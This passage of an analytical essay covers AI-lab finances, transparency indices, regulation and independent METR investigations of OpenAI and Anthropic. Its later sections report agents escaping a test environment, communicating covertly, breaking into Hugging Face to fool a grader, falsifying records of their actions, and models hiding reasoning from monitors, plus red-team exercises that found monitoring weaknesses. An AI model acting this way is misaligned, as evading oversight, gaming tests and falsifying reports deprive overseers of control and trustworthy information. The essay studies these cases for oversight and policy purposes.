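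This structure removes one way profit could increase the danger, because impatient shareholders cannot vote out a cautious chief executive. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and make its shares less attractive to employees as pay. But if the founders decided to race, shareholders who feared a catastrophe could not outvote them either. Anyone relying on the trust would need confidence in its members, whose powers the company can amend.

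Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay put off pressure from public shareholders, who judge a company's results every quarter. Private investors want returns too, but they can wait longer. Slow revenue growth might also have made it a poor time to sell shares to the public.

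### What a crash would do

A collapse in funding would probably slow AI research, the opposite of what people who worry about speculative investment usually fear. Laboratories would buy fewer chips, start fewer large training runs and lose staff. If safety researchers kept working, they would have more time, even without an agreement between rival laboratories to slow down.

They might not keep working, though. A company short of money is likely to protect the teams whose work it can sell, and safety research seldom brings in customers. The data centres would remain even if their owners failed. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, new owners bought optical cables cheaply and later companies built on them. Chips lose their value much faster than cables, but a well-funded rival or a government could still buy a lot of computing power at a discount. A crash might leave fewer competitors,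 which lowers the danger in some formal models, or it might replace a commercial race with a military one.

In its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a laboratory that spends the money on the chip maker's products, so trouble at one company quickly spreads to the other. The Bank also thought share prices looked "stretched" and depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect.

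None of this is a warning about human survival. Millions of people can lose their jobs and savings in a financial crisis, but economies have recovered from every crisis so far, whereas an existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery. Whether AI shares are overpriced is also a separate question from whether the technology is dangerous. Financial losses would affect the risk to survival only by changing what people do with the models. For example, a bankrupt laboratory's creditors would want to sell its most capable model, which would be one of its most valuable assets.

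## How much the laboratories and governments disclose

American securities law required Anthropic to publish its losses and its $895 billion in spending commitments before it sold shares. No law requires laboratories to publish a comparable account of what their unreleased models can do. Researchers who study the companies' openness have had to rely mainly on what the companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts these disclosures, and the AI Safety Index uses similar material to grade how carefully the companies behave.

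### Counting disclosures

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that can be used in many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Co-author Sayash Kapoor regards AI as a normal technology, so people who expect humans to stay in control of it can also want more openness.

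The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the company's safeguards. The remaining 36 concern how people obtain and use it. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

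The companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba fell in between, averaging 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big American companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, concern for reputation may prevent the worst secrecy without producing the "race to the top" that Anthropic's leaders describe. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so commerce may reward some openness, at least about what corporate customers want to know.

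The index's average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It fell in 2025 partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But leaving out two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, would raise the 2025 average only to about 46. Some companies also disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and its score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers.

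Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but they averaged only 30 points. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Anyone who has the weights can test a model for dangerous abilities without the developer's permission, which can be more useful than reading the developer's own test results. But the weights do not show what data went into the model, what the developer's risk assessment found or how people use the model. Nor do they show anything about the next model, which may already be in training.

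A high score, such as IBM's 95, does not mean that a company is safe, because a company can earn the same point for publishing an alarming risk evaluation as for a reassuring one. None of the 100 indicators covers what a company's unreleased models can do. The closest one covers whether the company publishes a roadmap of upcoming models and products.

### Grading safety from the outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety. The summer edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

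Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains that they knew about. They judged companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, and decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. The table gives the overall results and three of the domains:

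| | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C+ | D | B- |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | F | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | F | F | D |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
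| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The three companies that failed overall were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The industry was weakest in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

A company can be fairly open about its work and still score poorly on safety. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, and one reviewer called its plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

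The low grades are harder to interpret because, as the institute acknowledges, companies control most of the evidence. It is difficult to tell a company that takes few precautions from one that says little about them. DeepSeek, for example, might have better internal safeguards than its F suggests. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that exaggerated its precautions could get too high a grade.

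The institute is not a neutral judge either, because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement for that ban, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could share everything it knows about its models and still do badly on the endorsement indicator. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed or recalculate the results without these indicators.

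### Which secrets matter for human survival

Both indices combine facts that matter a great deal for human survival with facts that hardly do. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI system to have the ability, the tendency and the opportunity to undermine human control. A secret matters most if learning it would change a reasonable person's view of whether a system has any of these three.

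| Information | Bearing on existential risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water use | Little | The harm is real, but people could recover from it |
| Sources of training data | Mostly little | It mainly concerns copyright, privacy and pay |
| How companies divide their computing power | Some | It shows how fast they are trying to advance |
| Security against theft | Great | A less careful group could steal a dangerous model |
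| Abilities of unreleased models | Great | Dangerous abilities will probably appear there first |
| Safeguards on internal use | Great | They limit a model's opportunity to do harm |
| Incidents and failed tests | Great | They reveal bad tendencies and weak safeguards |

Ten of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclose none of the key information about their environmental impact. People who live near a data centre have good reason to want this information, but it would be of little use in estimating the chance of human extinction.

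Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses. A model trained on material from a test may get a misleading score, and outsiders who rely on that score would misjudge what the model can do.

Companies have begun to release more information that helps outsiders estimate how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic has published figures on how it divides its computing power, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released data on how well their models predict text. These disclosures do not help outsiders judge whether a particular model would try to escape.

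### Models that the public has never used

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from the companies' successes and accidents. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, notes that an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. The companies chose to announce these proofs. Unreleased models also carried out some of the year's worst security breaches, which the companies did not intend.

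OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had hacked three organisations during testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that important safeguards were off in both cases. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Anthropic said Claude was running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

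Testers can have good reasons to switch safeguards off. They will learn little about whether a model can break into computers if it refuses to try. But the test then needs stronger containment, because that is the main protection left, and in these cases it failed.

Gioino's article covers a September briefing in Washington by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank. Chan told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not identify one. He also doubted that the evaluations that laboratories publish before releasing a model represent how they have used it themselves. If he is right, even an honest report on a released product could describe a safer system than the one employees have been using for months.

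According to the AI Safety Index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external evaluations relate to internal use, and it indicated that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Index's reviewers judged OpenAI's risk assessment the best overall. They received their evidence in June, when OpenAI's agents had probably already been passing notes to one another, since Gioino writes that this went on for months before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing during the breach. With full openness, the public would have known as much as OpenAI did, but it might still not have learned of the problem, because a laboratory cannot disclose a danger it has not noticed.

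In November Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. She based this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests" and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

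These are serious reports from people who should know, but outsiders have no test results to check them against. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones. The companies' replies do little to confirm or refute the reports. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when this was costly.

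Employees could tell outsiders more if they felt safe doing so. According to the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Mills's sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

One proposal inside the companies is to stop selling the strongest models and use them only internally. This would keep the models away from criminals and reduce sales, but a laboratory could still use them to build their successors, which may be the largest competitive advantage. It could also leave the public knowing least about the strongest models, because companies usually publish their safety results when they release a model.

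### What the law requires in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop the most powerful models must assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which has little to do with human survival. Most of the information relevant to survival goes to the regulator rather than the public.

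The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can investigate a company and fine it up to 3% of its yearly revenue. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, the largest fine would be about $2 billion, enough to influence its decisions.

The Office has already used its power to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's breaches, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the first requests under the new rules dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question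 was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on December 6. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January.

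The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. Some lawyers think the exemption covers them, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption does cover these tests, European law applies fully to a model only after the period when its developer is most likely to run it without safeguards.

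### What the law requires in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. As enacted, the law has four main requirements for disclosure, each with a significant limit:

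- A company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.
- It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security, and it owes no such report on a model that it keeps to itself.
- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries.
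- It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The third requirement covers some of the most important information that laboratories withhold, but it helps outsiders only if they trust the state to understand the summaries and act on them.

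The fourth depends on a narrow definition. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and hacking a company normally causes neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face breach had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. That might qualify, but OpenAI would make the first judgment.

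The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone would give a leading laboratory little reason to reveal something that could shorten its lead by months. The law may still influence companies that fear bad publicity or a lawsuit from the state's attorney general, and it protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

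Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Under that agreement, large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. A new state office would oversee them, and fines could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The agreed starting date was January 1, 2027, so the law did not apply to the breaches of summer 2026.

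### An American testing framework that the public cannot read

The American government has also become more secretive about AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models and has published some of its findings, including the figures showing that a DeepSeek model was much easier than American models to manipulate into performing malicious tasks. In June 2026 officials told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo.

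The order, issued on June 2, called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. The White House finished the framework around August 1 and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download. During the review, developers would have to limit their employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who used it.

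Those limits would improve internal safety for a month. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models nearly ready for release, rather than early versions. The government might therefore learn little about what a model did during earlier months of internal use, and nothing about models a company never plans to sell.

The tests for dangerous hacking abilities are classified, as is the exact threshold that determines which models the framework covers. The framework itself is not classified, but an official told The Next Web "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms the government had not briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining.

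Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on September 1. It also wants to know the legal authority behind the reviews. The organisation argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The reviews are called voluntary, but a company might reasonably fear what would happen if it declined one, because in June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

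In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the case, but it then refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of October 30. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One was the seven-page framework. Another was a draft executive order that the government identified as the record dealing with its legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling laboratories which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

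The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and expose confidential business information. This is more plausible for a list of customers with early access to a powerful model than for all seven pages of a framework that officials had already shown to several companies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. When a new American model goes on sale, the public may not know whether the government reviewed it, what the review covered or whether the model failed any tests.

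## What outside investigators found when they were let in

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders examine material that the public could not see. Many of these outsiders came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Three of METR's investigations covered an attack by OpenAI's agents, the danger from Anthropic's models, and the speed of Anthropic's research. For each, readers can compare what the public had heard with what METR concluded from private evidence.

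### The attack on Hugging Face

The public first heard about the attack on July 16, 2026, when its victim, Hugging Face, disclosed a break-in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly a day later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had been testing the agents on difficult hacking problems, a few of which may have been impossible to solve. Press reports commonly described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test.

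OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and obtained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26 that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

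The investigators also corrected the story about cheating. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

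This account gives more reason to worry about loss of control than the earlier one. The agents completed projects that none of them could have completed alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active in the group during the main phase quickly joined in. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

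OpenAI's defences also looked weaker. In its own report, published the same day, the company admitted that it had missed early signs of trouble and had learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

Some of the details are reassuring. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wanted to falsify records were trying to deceive the grader rather than people. They didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which is why the investigators could read their motives. An agent that cares only about its score is not trying to take over the world, but these agents broke into another company for a score, so a trivial goal is not much protection. The investigators gave no probability of catastrophe, but their evidence should raise an outsider's estimate of how readily present models do things their developers would forbid.

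OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover and limited it to June 26 through July 13. The company excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for repairs. A compromise of a laboratory's own systems could reveal more about loss of control than an attack on someone else's, because the laboratory uses its own systems to store its models and monitor its agents.

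The investigators also had no mandate to examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. They could not, for example, establish whether the company had neglected its monitoring because it was in a hurry. If it had, that would have been direct evidence for the motive claim. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions it had given the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders cannot tell how strongly OpenAI had encouraged the agents to keep trying.

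OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' text. It let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had quoted more than 100, and they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text.

In OpenAI's favour, it let the investigators in voluntarily. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more records after they raised questions about the first set and noted gaps in the second. A company that wanted only a flattering report would probably not have done that. The records were so long and numerous that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They describe those agents as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

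Preparing for an outside investigation can itself uncover problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff noticed some that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records, which found no other incident as serious.

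### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August Anthropic published a risk report on its models as they stood on July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) give its main reasons for considering the risk low: its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

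METR reviewed this argument in October. Its reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

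The outside investigators' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

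Two people can agree that a risk is low and disagree about how long it will stay low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. One reader thinks a capable model would have a 10% chance of trying, and an attempt would have a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, which puts the risk at 0.04%. Another reader, who trusts the training and the safeguards less, uses 30% and 50% and gets 0.3%. Both might call the present risk low. But if a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the first reader's estimate rises to 1% and the second's to 7.5%.

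METR's position resembles the second reader's. Its agreement covered the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has since released a more capable one. Frontier laboratories also work hardest at making models more capable, which removes the protection that limited capability provides.

The private evidence mattered most on monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in it. METR had other reasons for doubt. In March one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October also revealed new weaknesses.

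Anthropic does not remove everything that embarrasses it. In the public report, it disclosed that for eleven months its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, about unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic may have withheld the other examples because they would show an attacker, or a model, how to avoid being noticed. That would be a good reason for secrecy, but the omissions still leave the public with too favourable a picture.

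### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The third investigation examined the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

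Anthropic's public sentence correctly gave the company's best guess, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's doubt, and a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.5. The doubt was important because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

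METR had much better access for this work than for its October review. From August 12 to October 29 it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

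| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| **METR's overall judgment** | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| **Anthropic's models on this index** | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **Other ways of analysing the scores** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **Models from all developers included** | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration would not be real, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and a model can improve quickly at those without improving as much at choosing which research to do.

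METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the guess is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. METR's main estimate therefore does not contradict Anthropic's public statement, which was only about AI's contribution and described the situation in July. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has so far made little difference to the speed of AI research.

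Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the main conclusions. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

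Publishing everything would not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. That ambiguity is also a reason to let more people see the evidence, because the conclusion depends heavily on the judgment of who reads it, and here the public has to accept METR's judgment.

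Anthropic could have blocked the October review completely, but it removed nothing from it. It did remove most of the best evidence from the November assessment, probably because that work dealt with how the company does its research, which is what its rivals would most like to know. A company can therefore give investigators generous access and still reveal little. Its motive need not be purely commercial. If the missing pages explained how to do AI research twice as fast, publishing them could speed up every other laboratory.

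### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to supply it or explain each redaction.

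On December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide either the full text or the missing information. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), she broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the information was highly sensitive commercially and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

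Byrne replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, and narrowed his request to a confidential copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

White's main reason is much weaker against this second request, because showing the text to a committee that keeps it secret does not help a rival. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Even METR, which specialises in handling such material, had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But that answer would imply that the company trusts an evaluator it chose and not an elected body whose job is to scrutinise it.

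The exchange partly supports the claim about motives. Anthropic's leaders say the public should know how fast AI is advancing, and the company accepts that METR's findings are serious, but it withheld the evidence for them, citing competition. This is evidence that rivalry keeps outsiders ignorant. Whether it also makes the models more dangerous depends on what better-informed outsiders would have done.

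### How independent is METR?

METR took part in all three investigations, so a bias at METR could affect all of them. In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to monitor it, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges also points to links through funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects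 that the parties always meant the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. Gyges objects that this is still a gift of the companies' main product. But METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and OpenAI's gift was worth less than 1% of that.

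METR depends much more on access than on money. A company that dislikes a report can decline the next visit, and METR has few other ways to see unreleased models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgment as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also confirms that the arrangement puts pressure on investigators even when the company asks for nothing.

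Gyges published the essay on September 16, before METR's October and November reports, which contain several things one would expect a captured evaluator to leave out. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, thought it might have crossed its own warning threshold, and told readers how much the company had removed. Anthropic also revised documents that METR had reviewed earlier in the year. For example, while METR (2026) was preparing its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude, it received a new version of the report and had to write a second review. METR is evidently willing to criticise Anthropic, but nobody outside can know whether it would be as frank about something that threatened the company's survival.

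The objection about size is harder to answer. METR told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person. That is enough to analyse test scores and interview fifteen people, but not to observe what thousands of employees and far more AI agents do every day.

Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026) in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the six-member team can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture,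 so it depends less on METR's judgment.

The announcement's stated goal is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. This would reduce opacity for outsiders only if the evaluators could pass on what they learn. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to judge their work. The November assessment did not include nearly enough published evidence for that.

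These arrangements remain voluntary, and companies can choose among evaluators. A week before Gyges's essay appeared, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Refusing one evaluator does not show that a company has something to hide, and Anthropic let METR see far more than a finished model. But when Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside laboratories, he compared them to bank supervisors, and a bank cannot choose which supervisor examines it.

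### How far three cases can be generalised

In each investigation, private evidence made at least one part of the public picture look worse. The agents at OpenAI were better organised than people had thought, Anthropic's monitoring was weaker, and Anthropic's research was probably advancing faster than its public wording suggested. These cases may not show that the truth inside laboratories is generally worse than the public account.

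Three cases are too few to show that private evidence is generally worse than the public account. If it were equally likely to be better or worse, all three investigations would still find it worse one time in eight. These three were also not a random sample. One followed a spectacular failure, and another dealt with a subject on which Anthropic had unusually valuable secrets. An investigation that confirmed what a company had already said would have attracted less attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

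Because companies could refuse to be investigated, the investigations could also have missed worse problems. A company with more to hide would have had more reason to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed, had the two highest grades in the AI Safety Index. None of METR's investigations described here covered xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the three companies that failed the index, so the results provide almost no evidence about them.

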